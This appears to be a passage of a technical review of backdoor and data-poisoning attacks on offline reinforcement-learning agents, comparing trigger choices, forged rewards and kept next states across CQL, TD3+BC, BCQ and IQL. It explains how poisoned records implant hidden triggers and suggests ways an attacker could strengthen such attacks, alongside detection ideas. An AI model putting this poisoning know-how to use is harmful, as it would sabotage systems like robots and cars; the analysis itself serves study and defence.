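Zhao and colleagues tested the trigger by attacking CQL with either BAFFLE's medians or their own rare combination, which uses a high reading, while keeping the rest of CS-GBA the same. Return without the trigger differed most in Hopper, where the policy earned 978 after poisoning with the medians and 1941 with the rare combination. In Walker2D, showing the trigger every 10 steps reduced return to 2741 with the medians and 452 with the rare combination.

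The median trigger sometimes gives a lower return than the rare combination. With the trigger every 20 steps in Walker2D, return was 3021 with the medians and 3166 with the rare combination. But the policy with the median trigger also earned less when the trigger was absent, 3195 against 3430, so the trigger lowered its return by less. The table shows the share of its clean return that each policy lost, with the medians first and the rare combination second.

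| | Walker2D | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean return | 3195 / 3430 | 4702 / 4726 | 978 / 1941 |
| Loss, one step in every 10 | 14% / 87% | 30% / 39% | 97% / 98% |
| Loss, one step in every 20 | 5% / 8% | 17% / 22% | 5% / 29% |
| Loss, one step in every 50 | 2% / 7% | 8% / 10% | −1% / 1% |
| Loss, 5 steps in a row | 13% / 42% | 1% / 2% | 12% / 32% |
| Loss, 10 steps in a row | 22% / 48% | 1% / 4% | 16% / 36% |
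| Loss, 20 steps in a row | 32% / 48% | 2% / 8% | 16% / 35% |

The rare combination gives the lower triggered return in only ten of the eighteen comparisons, but it reduces the policy's return by a larger fraction of its clean return in all eighteen. Clean return is also higher with the rare combination in all three tasks. These results support the rare combination more strongly than the ablation of bad actions supported gradient search, although they too are single values with no measure of spread.

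The experiment does not isolate the reason. The two triggers differ in their values, in how the attacker chooses the readings and, if the medians follow BAFFLE's design, in how many readings they change. A better test would keep the high reading and raise the readings correlated with it to match, so that every value stayed the same distance from its median but the combination became ordinary. If the backdoor then weakened, the broken correlation would be the reason.

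Zhao and colleagues attribute the low Hopper return to the network mistaking ordinary states for triggered ones and taking the bad action there. Median values lie where clean records are dense, and the resulting low local poison share would produce this confusion. This is the most natural reading of the result, but they did not check it directly, for example by measuring how often the poisoned policy takes the bad action in clean states near the medians.

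However, median trigger values do not always ruin a policy's clean performance, and a policy can earn only about 1,000 even when the trigger doesn't use medians. After poisoning with CS-GBA's own trigger, IQL earned 1057 in Hopper when the trigger was absent, about the same as the 1006 it earned after BAFFLE's attack. BCQ kept a clean return above 2150 after either attack. Gong and colleagues also used median values against CQL, with twice the poison fraction and a larger Hopper dataset that includes expert data, and their policy still earned 3075. A Hopper robot that stood still for a full episode would also earn about 1,000, and average returns do not show whether the poisoned robots stood still or hopped for a while and fell.

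### Does CQL penalize unusual triggers?

Zhao and colleagues give a second reason to avoid conspicuous triggers. They write that CQL's regularizer, the part of its training that lowers values, detects and suppresses triggers outside the data.

This misdescribes CQL. For a state in the dataset, CQL lowers the values of actions the policy might choose relative to the value of the action recorded there. It has no term that lowers the value of a whole state for being unusual. Once the attacker has written a triggered state into the dataset, the bad action is the recorded one, and the penalty lowers the values of the alternatives. A more distinctive trigger should therefore help the attack, since fewer clean records remain nearby to supply good actions. Zhao and colleagues correctly describe the penalty as one on unsupported actions when they explain their search for bad actions.

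BAFFLE's driving results also count against the claim. A pure white square in the corner of a camera image is conspicuous, yet CQL learned to respond to it. Showing the square every ten steps cut CQL's return from 419 to 290, a drop of 23.0%, slightly more than the average of 20.1% over the nine algorithms.

Gong and colleagues also tested activation clustering, a detection method that shows how distinctly each network represents the trigger. It feeds clean and triggered observations through the trained network and sorts the outputs of the second-to-last layer into two groups. Gong and colleagues scored how well the smaller group matched the triggered observations, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. For CQL, the score was 1.0 in Carla-Lane, 0.82 in Walker2D, 0.21 in Hopper and 0 in Half-Cheetah. In Carla-Lane, the CQL network evidently still represented the white patch, because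 the triggered images formed a separate group.

With that separation, a defender who holds some triggered images can find the rest. But a backdoor can work without it. In Half-Cheetah, where clustering failed completely, showing the trigger every ten steps still reduced CQL's performance by 32.6%. Plausible trigger values help the attacker evade filters and detectors of this sort, but they don't stop CQL from penalizing the bad action.

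### The false reading alone, and the trigger with noise

The false reading itself causes little of the damage in BAFFLE. Its triggers lowered the performance of clean agents by only 3.3% on average, with a drop of 4.0% in the robot tasks and 1.3% in Carla-Lane, where the patch hides very little of the image.

Zhao and colleagues do not report testing their trigger on clean agents. They need that control more than Gong and colleagues do, because a high reading that contradicts its neighbors could disturb a clean policy more than three median readings would. Their other experiments allow a rough estimate of this effect. When they poisoned randomly chosen Walker2D records with the same trigger and the same kind of bad action, CQL's return fell from 3485 to 2972 when the trigger appeared every 10 steps. If the two poisoned policies are about equally sensitive to false readings, the reading itself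 removes at most about 15% of clean return, far less than the 87% that the full attack removes.

A trigger in use will rarely match the trained one exactly, because sensors and cameras add noise. Gong and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the velocity values and, in Carla-Lane, to every pixel of the image. The average drop in return was 30.4% with the noise and 31.0% without it, and they conclude that the backdoors are robust.

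Some agents changed by more than this average, in both directions. In Walker2D, noise cut IQL's drop from 34.7% to 15.9% but raised the drop for an agent trained by plain imitation from 59.0% to 72.9%. The average absolute change over the 36 agents is about 3.6 points. For CQL, noise weakened the backdoor in all four tasks, by 0.5 to 6.2 points. The Carla-Lane comparison may mix two trigger schedules, because Gong and colleagues say they showed the trigger every 20 steps, but most of the figures without noise match those for 20 triggered steps in a row.

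The backdoor usually survives small errors in the trigger, which means the networks respond to a range of values around it and not only to the exact ones. Ordinary states that fall within that range can therefore set off the backdoor by accident.

### Other cars as the trigger

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses maneuvers by other vehicles as triggers, so the attacker doesn't need to falsify sensor readings. An attacker could perform the maneuver on a real road without accessing the victim's software, but so far the experiments have been run only in MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

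The driving attack uses three triggers. In the simplest, two cars pass the victim at once, one on each side. In the second, one car passes while another overtakes, and in the third, one car brakes suddenly in front while another overtakes. The bad action is a sudden left turn or sudden braking, so this attack needs no weak policy. To produce a maneuver, the attacker gives each car driving rules and a formal condition, such as reaching a certain area within a certain time. A score measures how well the path meets the condition, and the attacker varies starting positions and speeds until the score is positive.

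Making these records requires more access than editing a file. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker is a company that annotates driving data, but their method records new drives in the simulator with the attacker's cars present. An annotator who only labels existing recordings could not easily do that.

They tested BCQ and four other agents, but not CQL, IQL or TD3+BC. Behavior cloning (BC) imitates the recorded actions, and BC-safe does the same using only trajectories with a low safety cost. COptiDICE estimates how to reweight the recorded data toward a better policy within a safety limit, and CDT is a sequence model trained for the same purpose. The table gives results for the easiest of three driving tasks. The failure rate is the share of trips on which the car did not reach its destination.

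| Agent | Return, trained on clean data | Return, poisoned, no trigger | Return, poisoned, with trigger | Failure rate without trigger | Failure rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 211 | 95 | 50 | 33% | 90% |
| BCQ | 391 | 391 | 132 | 0% | 69% |
| COptiDICE | 388 | 368 | 8 | 0% | 100% |
| BC-safe | 216 | 97 | 51 | 35% | 92% |
| CDT | 290 | 292 | 145 | 15% | 73% |

The attack worked best against COptiDICE. It did not change BCQ's clean return, but it more than halved the clean return of the two imitation agents. BC-safe's filter gave no protection, because the poisoned trajectories have a low safety cost and pass through it. More complicated maneuvers were harder to teach. COptiDICE's return with the trigger was 8 for the first maneuver, in which two cars passed together, 15 for the second and 131 for the third.

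Chen and colleagues also tested maneuvers that resemble the trigger. At first, a single passing car was enough to activate the backdoor in an agent trained to react to two. They then added "patch trajectories", which show similar maneuvers with the correct driving response, in equal number to the poisoned ones. In the easiest task, this reduced the failures caused by maneuvers resembling the two-car trigger from every trip to none, while the real trigger still worked every time.

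This is direct evidence that look-alike records matter. The patch trajectories put good actions just outside the trigger, which makes the network draw a tighter boundary around it, while UBA-ORL's camouflage trajectories put good actions on the trigger and suppress the backdoor. Patches that are too similar to the trigger can also weaken the backdoor. When Chen and colleagues allowed maneuvers more similar to the trigger, the failure rate with the real trigger fell from 100% to 91% for two passing cars and from 90% to 79% for the third maneuver.

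The maneuvers also have to be rare in ordinary traffic. In a sample of recorded American traffic, Chen and colleagues found the two-car pass in 0.13% of passing events and the other two maneuvers in 0.10% and 0.065%, though they call the last two figures approximations. At about one passing event in 770, the two-car pass is rare in a single test drive but not across a fleet. A car that others pass 30 times a day would meet this trigger by chance about once a month, and the resulting sudden left turns would soon expose the backdoor.

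A narrower trigger would reduce these accidents, but the network limits how narrow it can be. Chen and colleagues tried to make the backdoor respond only to cars passing at 60 miles an hour, but it responded at speeds from 25 to 80. Adding patch trajectories at other speeds did not fix this.

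## What the record says about reward and the next state

Besides the trigger and the bad action, a poisoned record contains a reward and a next state. The attack turns a clean transition into

$$(s, a, r, s') \;\longrightarrow\; (\tilde s, \tilde a, \tilde r, s')$$

where s̃ is the triggered state, ã the bad action and r̃ the new reward. The next state s' does not change. It is the state that followed the original action, so the record pairs a harmful action with the outcome of a good one.

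Zhao and colleagues write out all four parts of the poisoned transition and keep the original next state. Gong and colleagues give only the state, action and reward, so the next state depends on how the file is laid out. Some files store each transition with its own next state. Others store an episode's observations in order, and the training code reads the next state from the following row. Overwriting a row in place keeps its original next state in both layouts, but in an ordered file the triggered state also becomes the next state of the previous row.

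BAFFLE's pseudocode separates the records to poison from the rest of the dataset and later rejoins the two parts. A program that did this literally to an ordered file would pair each bad action with an unrelated next state. However, the paper's text describes replacing the selected records, which suggests an edit in place.

### Where the error in the target comes from

The critic moves its estimate for the bad action toward r̃ + γV(s'), where V(s') is the value of the best action in the next state. As an invented example, suppose a walking robot earns a reward of 3 per step and γ = 0.99, so a state in mid-stride is worth 3 / (1 − 0.99) = 300. Suppose the bad action makes the robot fall one time in three, so the true next state is worth 200 on average. The attacker raises the reward for that action from 3 to 4.

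| Action, reward and next state | Reward | γ × value of next state | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded action, unaltered | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Bad action, true reward and true successor | 3 | 198 | 201 |
| Bad action, raised reward, true successor | 4 | 198 | 202 |
| Bad action, original reward, kept successor | 3 | 297 | 300 |
| Bad action, raised reward, kept successor | 4 | 297 | 301 |

The poisoned target in the last row is 100 too high. Keeping the original next state accounts for 99 of that, and raising the reward accounts for 1. If the attacker recorded the true next state instead, the bad action would need a reward above 102 to look better than the good one. Typical rewards in the dataset are around 3.

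Keeping the original next state in the record hides any future loss the bad action causes, so it has a large effect only when the action does lasting harm. BAFFLE's Half-Cheetah results give a rough idea of the size. When the trigger appears every 10 steps, CQL's return falls from 4700 to 3048, or 16.5 for each of the 100 triggered steps. The loss per triggered step is 13.7 with a trigger every 20 steps and 17.6 with one every 50. The agent normally earns only about 4.7 per step, so most of the loss must come in the steps that follow. These losses are well below the 99 in the example, partly because this robot cannot end an episode by falling, but they are still probably several times what the reward edit adds.

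The last two rows of the table show that the reward does have a separate effect. Keeping the successor gives the bad and good actions equal values of 300, and the higher reward puts the bad action ahead by only 1. The poisoned data contain no good action in the triggered state, so the critic has to estimate its value from similar clean states and could easily be off by more than 1. Conservative learners also favor actions that appear in the data, which here means the bad action, and this preference may well matter more than the extra point of reward.

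Falls are an exception. If the original transition ended the episode, the target includes no next-state value and is just 4, so the critic learns that the bad action is nearly worthless. These records are too rare to matter much in Walker2D, where the dataset contains at most about 1,200 falls. Random selection at a 10% poison fraction would pick about 120 of them among 100,000 poisoned records. CS-GBA might pick more, because falls are hard to predict and it selects for large temporal-difference errors, but even all 1,200 would make up only 2.4% of its 50,000 records.

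A defender could also look for the mismatch between action and outcome by training a model to predict the next state from the state and action, then inspecting the records with the largest prediction errors. Poisoned records should have large errors both because the trigger has altered the state and because the agent never took the recorded action. Gong and colleagues tried activation clustering and two other standard detection methods, all of which examine the trained network. Neither they nor Zhao and colleagues report checking whether the recorded next states follow from the recorded actions.

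### Why BAFFLE uses the 75th percentile

BAFFLE gives every poisoned record the same reward, the 75th percentile of rewards in the clean dataset. Gong and colleagues say this is high enough to mislead the agent when the trigger appears and has a negligible effect on normal performance. They also say many very high rewards would look suspicious. They report no results for any other percentile, so their experiments show that this value works, but not that it works better than others.

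Because the edit sets the reward to a fixed number, it lowers the reward in about a quarter of randomly chosen records, where the original was already higher. If a record in the example had an original reward of 5, the target would be 302 for the good action and 301 for the bad one. In the robot tasks, the records with lowered rewards come mostly from the fastest parts of the stride, since reward depends mainly on forward speed. The reward edit therefore works slightly against the attacker at some of the moments when a bad action might do the most harm.

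The maximum reward would avoid this, and the text of the CS-GBA paper specifies it, but the paper's algorithm uses the 75th percentile. Zhao and colleagues write that the maximum reward "dominates the Bellman update", but it would not in a dataset like the one in the example. A maximum of 6 would raise the target from 301 to 303, and 297 of that would still come from the next state. The two versions differ more in how consistently they favor the bad action, because replacing a reward with the maximum never lowers it, while replacing it with the 75th percentile sometimes does. The share of rewards lowered in CS-GBA may be more or less than a quarter, because the attack does not select records at random.

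Even if the reward is moderate, 100,000 copies of it would stand out in a simple count of repeated values, as would the trigger's fixed velocities.

### Single steps and whole episodes

Gong and colleagues describe their method as poisoning randomly selected experiences, which means single timesteps. But in their reply to the conference reviewers, they say they randomly sampled episodes. The difference matters because the reward edit is far more powerful in a poisoned episode than in a poisoned timestep.

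When a poisoned record leads back to a clean next state, the raised reward counts once. Now suppose the attacker poisons n steps in a row, so that every next state within the run also carries the trigger. If each reward goes up by e, the target for the first record goes up by

$$e\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99 and e = 1, this is 1 for a single step, 18 for 20 steps, 63 for 100 steps and almost 100 for a full episode of 1,000. If the attacker writes a constant reward r\* throughout a long episode, the value of the early states approaches r\* / (1 − γ). That limit is 400 for a reward of 4 and 600 for a reward of 6, so the difference between the 75th percentile and the maximum is no longer trivial.

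But a constant reward can also become too low. Suppose the learner improves on the data and earns 4.5 per step, so clean states are worth 450. In a fully poisoned episode with a reward of 4, the triggered states are still worth only 400, and the bad action now looks worse than the good one. With a single poisoned step, the bad action's value rises as the policy improves, because its target includes the value of a clean next state.

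Poisoning whole episodes in this way also requires the trigger to appear in the next states. In an ordered file, this happens automatically. If the file stores next states separately, the attacker would have to edit them too, but Zhao and colleagues list only the state, action and reward as things their attacker can modify.

### Learning from the wrong rewards

There is good evidence that some offline learners do well even when every reward is wrong. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents for their 2023 study of five algorithms, including CQL and IQL. As well as negating the rewards, they tried replacing each one with zero or a random number between 0 and 1. On the Walker2D and Half-Cheetah datasets collected by experts, all five algorithms reached expert-level performance with wrong rewards.

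They attribute this to pessimism, which keeps the policy within the recorded behavior, whether or not an expert produced it. In most of the Hopper and Walker2D datasets, long episodes earn more reward because the short ones ended in a fall, so a policy that stays within the recorded states also tends to stay upright.

The effect disappears on datasets that mix the behavior of several policies, where agents trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than agents trained with true ones. In Half-Cheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the average recorded behavior. IQL coped better with wrong rewards than CQL, which failed almost completely in Walker2D except on the expert data.

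The data near the trigger may resemble an expert dataset in showing few alternative actions. If the local poison share is high, they contain little besides the bad action, so a learner that stays within the data has to take it. Some learners might therefore acquire the backdoor even if the attacker left the rewards alone. Li and colleagues' results do not establish this, because their experiments replaced all the rewards but left every action with its true next state, whereas BAFFLE and CS-GBA alter the rewards of 5% to 10% of the records and break the link between action and outcome. CQL's failure in Walker2D also suggests that rewards can matter to a conservative method.

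### Why fixed rewards can fail online

The early Atari attack TrojDRL relies on rewards, giving the agent +1 for the attacker's target action in a triggered state and −1 for any other. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea prove in *SleeperNets* (2024) that fixed rewards of this kind, +c and −c, can fail however large c is.

They construct two small tasks to show this. In the first, the target action in the triggered state returns c, but another action returns more than 2c when the discount factor exceeds 0.5. Raising c does not help because both returns grow with it. In the second task, the agent should take the shorter of two paths, but the longer one gives it more chances to collect the bonus in triggered states. The agent therefore learns to take the longer path, and its ordinary performance suffers.

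SleeperNets therefore makes the reward depend on what comes next. In its theoretical form, the reward in a triggered state is

$$\tilde r = \mathbb{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where a⁺ is the target action and the first term is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise. Adding the usual γV(s') cancels the second term, so the target action is worth exactly 1 and every other action 0, whatever their consequences. The attack also adjusts the reward of the preceding step, so that entering a triggered state does not change the value of the ordinary state before it.

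In practice, the attacker estimates V from the rest of the completed episode. Rathbun and colleagues tested this on agents trained online in six environments, including driving, trading and Atari tasks. The agents took the target action in 100% of triggered states in all six environments. With a version of TrojDRL that altered only observations and rewards, the rate ranged from 57.2% to 99.8%.

The first of the two failures arises because an online agent experiences the real consequences of the target action, and the attacker's reward has to outweigh them. An offline attacker who swaps the action but keeps the next state avoids this problem because the record doesn't include those consequences. A reward as modest as the 75th percentile can therefore be enough offline. If the attacker recorded the true next states, the problem would return.

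The second failure is also less of a danger with isolated poisoned records. When every transition stores its own clean next state, no recorded action leads to a triggered state, so the critic learns no bonus for reaching one. In an ordered file, some recorded actions lead to triggered states, but BAFFLE selects records at random, which spreads the extra reward across the dataset rather than concentrating it on one path.

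Copying the SleeperNets reward into BAFFLE's records would probably backfire. The bad action would have a target of 1, while the critic would still value the good action at about 300, based on similar clean states. An online agent tries other actions in triggered states and learns that they are worth 0, but BAFFLE's dataset has no records of those actions in triggered states. The attacker would have to add them, and in the example each would need a reward of −297. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that their method can require very large reward changes, which a victim could detect by looking for outliers.

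### Daze, an attack that changes no rewards

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, implant a backdoor without changing or even observing any reward. Their attacker publishes a simulator in which a developer trains an agent online. With a small probability at each step, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns. If the agent responds with the target action or a close enough one, the simulator returns the same state without the trigger and the agent continues normally. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices and executes random actions for several steps.

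The developer's own reward function then teaches the agent to respond to the trigger. Random actions nearly always earn less than the agent's own, so the agent loses reward if it ignores the trigger but not if it takes the target action. Assuming that random actions are never part of an optimal policy, Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal agent in the altered simulator always takes the target action when triggered and also behaves optimally in the original task.

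Daze was tested in Half-Cheetah and Hopper with the trigger in 1% of steps. The target action set every torque to −1, and an attempt counted as successful if every torque came within 0.2 of −1.

| | Half-Cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, Daze | 92.4% | 94.1% |
| Success rate, TrojDRL adapted to torques | 20.3% | 25.6% |
| Success rate, SleeperNets adapted to torques | 3.3% | 7.5% |
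| Clean return, Daze | 1628 | 2322 |
| Clean return, no poisoning | 1736 | 2085 |

The wide margin may be partly due to the adaptations. TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for tasks with a short list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues suggest that reward attacks may need a more novel extension to work reliably with torques. The trigger was also unusually easy to learn, because it was an extra number added to the state solely as a flag.

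Daze shows that changing what happens after an action can be enough to implant a backdoor. It makes the alternatives to the target action turn out badly, whereas BAFFLE and CS-GBA keep the original next state, which makes the bad action appear to turn out well. Daze also controls what actually happens during training, which an attacker can't do with a fixed dataset.

An offline attacker could imitate it by writing records that pair a triggered state and a good action with the state that follows a stumble, though neither BAFFLE nor CS-GBA does this. In the earlier example, a next state worth 50 would cut the good action's target from 300 to 52.5 with no change to the reward. The attacker would need to edit next states, and because the records would show good actions in triggered states, a learner that imitates its data might copy those actions.

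### The test that neither study ran

Gong and colleagues do not test BAFFLE without the raised reward. In their only ablation, they show the trigger to agents trained on clean data. Zhao and colleagues vary the choice of records, the trigger, the source of the bad actions and the poison fraction, but they change the reward in every version. The published results therefore don't show how much of the damage depends on the raised reward. The raised reward cannot be essential for every learner, since behavior cloning uses no rewards and still acquires the backdoor.

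The question would be easy to settle with a simulator. One could place the robot in each recorded state, apply the bad action and note the true next state, then build four poisoned datasets, one for each combination of original or raised reward and original or true next state. If the arithmetic above is right, restoring the original reward should weaken the backdoor only slightly if the original next state is kept. Recording the true next state should weaken it a great deal in methods that choose actions mainly by their estimated value, and much less in methods that mainly imitate.

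## Learners that stay close to recorded actions: TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL

Behavior cloning trains a network to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. It doesn't use the reward or the next state, so forging them has no effect, and the method shows what the trigger and the bad action can do by themselves. When actions are torques, the usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions. If the network cannot distinguish the states in several records, the prediction that minimizes this loss is the average of their actions.

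Gong and colleagues trained cloning agents on BAFFLE's poisoned datasets and showed them the trigger for 20 steps in a row. Across the four tasks, these agents lost an average of 59.9% by the normalized measure, and in Hopper their return fell from 3544 to 699. The false reading itself explains little of this loss, since clean agents lost only 3.3% when the trigger appeared in one step out of every 20, while the poisoned cloning agents lost 41.9%. Pairing a trigger with a bad action can therefore be enough to implant a backdoor, even when training ignores the reward.

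Part of the 59.9% is measured from a low base, because the cloning agent earned only 835 in Walker2D without the trigger. The poison probably didn't cause this low score, since cloning also does badly on clean data for this task. In *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, it scores 11.4 on D4RL's scale, compared with 79.7 for TD3+BC.

In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor without changing any recorded actions. Their policy plays a car-racing game, seeing a 96×96 image and choosing between gas, brake, left, right and doing nothing. They put a 3×3 red patch in the corner of 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator had pressed gas (2.3% of the whole dataset). The policy trained on this data chose gas in 96% of patched frames, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch,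 the two policies scored almost the same, 839 and 841.

Every patched frame in that dataset is recorded with the gas action, so no record contradicts the link between patch and gas. Each of these actions is a sensible driving decision, so searching the records for bad actions would find nothing. Gas becomes a bad action only when the attacker shows the patch in a bend.

When Kalra and colleagues patched every frame whose recorded action was gas, ordinary driving collapsed. They suspect that training became unstable. A simpler explanation may be that no unpatched frame was paired with gas, so the policy could have learned to accelerate only when the patch was present.

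An attacker targeting a walking robot could not easily copy this method, because data recorded from a robot that walks well cont
 few torques that would make it fall. An agent can also follow the trigger without losing much reward. In the racing game, showing 100 red patches at random moments lowered the average reward only from 833 to 795.

### TD3+BC and the pull of the recorded action

TD3+BC adds a critic to behavior cloning. Its actor maximizes

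$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda\, Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2\right], \qquad \lambda = \frac{2.5}{\text{mean}\,|Q|}$$

where a is the recorded action. The first term rewards actions with a high estimated value, and the second charges the actor for leaving the recorded one. Dividing by the average size of Q keeps the two terms comparable. Torques lie between −1 and 1, so the squared distance for one torque is at most 4, while a critic's raw estimates may run into the hundreds.

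Consider a robot with a single torque in a triggered state. The bad action is −0.8, the good action is 0.6, and the local poison share is 70%, so 70% of similar-looking records show the bad action. These numbers are invented. The cloning term alone would give the average,

$$0.7 \times (-0.8) + 0.3 \times 0.6 = -0.38$$

Now suppose that the critic recognizes the bad action as bad, and that its estimate rises toward the good action by 0.2 × mean|Q| per unit of torque. The actor settles where the two terms balance:

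$$2.5 \times 0.2 - 2\,(\pi + 0.38) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi = -0.13$$

The critic has moved the torque by 0.25, about a quarter of the way from −0.38 to the good action. With this slope, the shift is always a tenth of the constant in the numerator of λ, which is 2.5 here. A smaller constant gives cloning more weight, so lowering it to 1 leaves the torque at −0.28, while raising it to 4 brings the torque to 0.02.

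The cloning term copies the attacker's action, but a developer can't just turn it off, because offline training depends on it. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that without the term, the algorithm does badly on nearly all the datasets except some random ones. In the same paper, weighting constants of 2 and 3 worked about equally well, while 1 and 4 began to hurt performance on some tasks.

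More weight on the critic would help only if the critic were right. With an average value of 300, the slope in this example makes the good action worth 84 more than the bad one. BAFFLE's forged records instead make the bad action worth slightly more. In the earlier example, keeping the original next state and raising the reward gave the bad action a value of 301, against 300 for the good one. If the estimate changes evenly between the two actions, this difference of 1 moves the torque only 0.003 toward the bad action. The raised reward therefore has little effect, and TD3+BC behaves almost exactly like plain cloning.

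Averaging can also weaken the attack. A torque of −0.38 appears in neither the clean nor the poisoned records, and it may do little harm in a state where −0.8 would topple the robot. The attacker needs a high local share of poisoned records to make TD3+BC output the full bad action. In ordinary states that resemble the trigger, the same averaging shifts the normal walking action toward the bad one. A local poison share of 10% would move the cloned torque from 0.6 to 0.46, which might slow the robot slightly without making it fall.

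TD3+BC also rescales every number in the state to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reading with a small natural range then carries as much weight in the network's input as one with a large range, which helps an attacker whose trigger uses a small-range reading. Rescaling does not make median values look unusual, since the median of a symmetrically distributed reading becomes 0, in the middle of the ordinary data.

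### BCQ and its candidate actions

BCQ's generative model proposes several actions, and a second network adjusts each one within a small range to raise its estimated value. The critic then scores the adjusted actions, and the policy takes the best one. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) describes the generative model as a way to eliminate unseen actions. This does not protect against poisoning, because the attacker has put the bad action in the training data.

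Fujimoto and colleagues wanted a policy of this kind to choose actions close to the data, prefer actions that lead to familiar states, and maximize value. A poisoned record meets all three aims. Its action is in the data because the attacker put it there. Its next state is usually an ordinary moment in the gait, similar to states in many other records, and its forged outcome gives it a high value.

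BCQ penalizes actions that lead to unfamiliar states, but the poisoned record avoids this penalty. BCQ trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates to value each next state. The critics tend to disagree about states the data hardly cover, so the lower estimate makes actions leading there less attractive. The next state kept in the poisoned record is well covered, so the critics should roughly agree on its value. An accurate record of the stumble might have contained a next state the data hardly cover, and the action would then have been penalized.

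The forged outcome also undermines a guarantee. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in a deterministic problem with finitely many states and actions, the batch-constrained form of Q-learning does at least as well as the behavior policy from any state in the data. In their analysis, learning from a dataset amounts to solving a decision problem whose transition probabilities are the observed frequencies:

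$$p_{\mathcal{B}}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s, a, s')}{\sum_{\tilde s} N(s, a, \tilde s)}$$

Here N counts how often the dataset shows action a in state s leading to a given next state. For a forged record that appears once, this probability is 1, although the real robot might never reach that next state by taking that action. The learner therefore finds a good policy for the environment described by the dataset. The theorem does not cover the robot tasks, which have continuous states, but the practical algorithm relies on the same assumption that recorded outcomes really happened.

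If the dataset pairs the trigger only with bad actions, most of BCQ's candidates are bad, and the critic has no better action to select. BCQ's adjustment to each candidate is too small to help. With a limit of 0.05, a candidate at −0.8 could move only to −0.75, still far from the good action at 0.6.

When the actions are mixed, BCQ behaves very differently from a cloning agent because its critic usually has both good and bad candidates to choose from, and it picks the one it ranks highest. Suppose the generative model reproduces the mix faithfully and proposes ten candidates. With a local poison share of 30%, the chance that at least one candidate is bad is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, so BCQ takes the bad action 97% of the time if the forged values put it ahead by even one point. With a share of 70%, the chance that at least one candidate is good is also 97%, so BCQ still takes the good action that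 often if the critic values it one point higher.

The raised reward could therefore affect BCQ more than its size suggests, because one extra point can break the tie between the two actions. Errors in the critic can also break the tie, in favor of either action.

### IQL and its weighted imitation

IQL uses a network V to estimate how good the better recorded actions in a state are. It trains V with the loss

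$$L_V = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\right]$$

With τ = 0.5, the loss is half the ordinary squared error, and V is the average value of the recorded actions. Kostrikov and colleagues use τ = 0.7 for the robot tasks. The loss then weights the squared error by 0.7 when an action is worth more than V and by 0.3 when it is worth less, so V settles above the average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. V is an expectile of the action values, a statistic related to the quantile.

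The critic learns from V through the loss

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

and the policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

The logarithm grows as the policy makes the recorded action more likely, so this last step is behavior cloning with a weight on each record. Actions valued above V get weights above 1, and those valued below V get weights below 1. The constant β sets how strongly value affects the weights, and so "interpolates between extracting the behavior policy or the greedy one" (*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience*, 2025). At β = 0, all weights are 1 and IQL is plain cloning.

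IQL never evaluates unrecorded actions, so when the data for a triggered state contain only the bad action, it has no alternative to compare. V has only one value to fit, and the expectile of a single number is that number, so Q and V nearly agree and the weight is close to e⁰, or 1. Lowering the recorded reward by 100 would lower both Q and V by 100 and leave the weight unchanged, so IQL clones the action whatever its reward. Recording the true next state would not help either, because it too would change Q and V together.

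The reward does matter when good actions appear in states that IQL cannot tell from triggered ones. Suppose the local poison share is 30% and the critic values the bad action 0.5 above the good one. With τ = 0.7, V happens to land exactly halfway between the two values. At β = 3, which Kostrikov and colleagues use for the robot tasks, the bad records get a weight of e^0.75, or 2.12, and the good ones a weight of e^−0.75, or 0.47. The bad action's share of the total weight is

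$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.12}{0.3 \times 2.12 + 0.7 \times 0.47} = 66\%$$

so a minority of the records ends up with two thirds of the influence. If the critic valued the bad action 0.5 below the good one, its share would fall to 9%. The outcome also depends heavily on β. Kostrikov and colleagues use 0.5 for the robot-hand and kitchen tasks, which would give a share of 35%, and 10 for the Ant Maze tasks, in which a four-legged robot finds its way through a maze. That setting would give 98%.

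IQL's robot policy outputs a bell curve of torques with the same width in every state. A single bell curve cannot represent two separate clusters, so its center moves to their weighted average. With the torques used above, a share of 66% puts the center at −0.32, compared with 0.18 for unweighted cloning. IQL can therefore dilute the bad action as TD3+BC does, but its critic sets each record's weight.

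IQL and TD3+BC respond very differently to the same difference in value. TD3+BC divides Q by its average size, so an extra point has little effect when that average is 300. IQL does not, and at β = 3 an extra point multiplies the bad action's relative weight by e³, about 20, which would raise its share from 30% to 90%. A moderate edit to the reward that barely affects TD3+BC might therefore determine what IQL does in a mixed state.

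The size of this effect depends on the victim's code. Kostrikov and colleagues rescale the rewards in the robot tasks before training, which changes how much an extra point of reward counts. They also cap the weights at 100, so a few records cannot take over the policy entirely because of a large error in the critic.

### The same records in four learners

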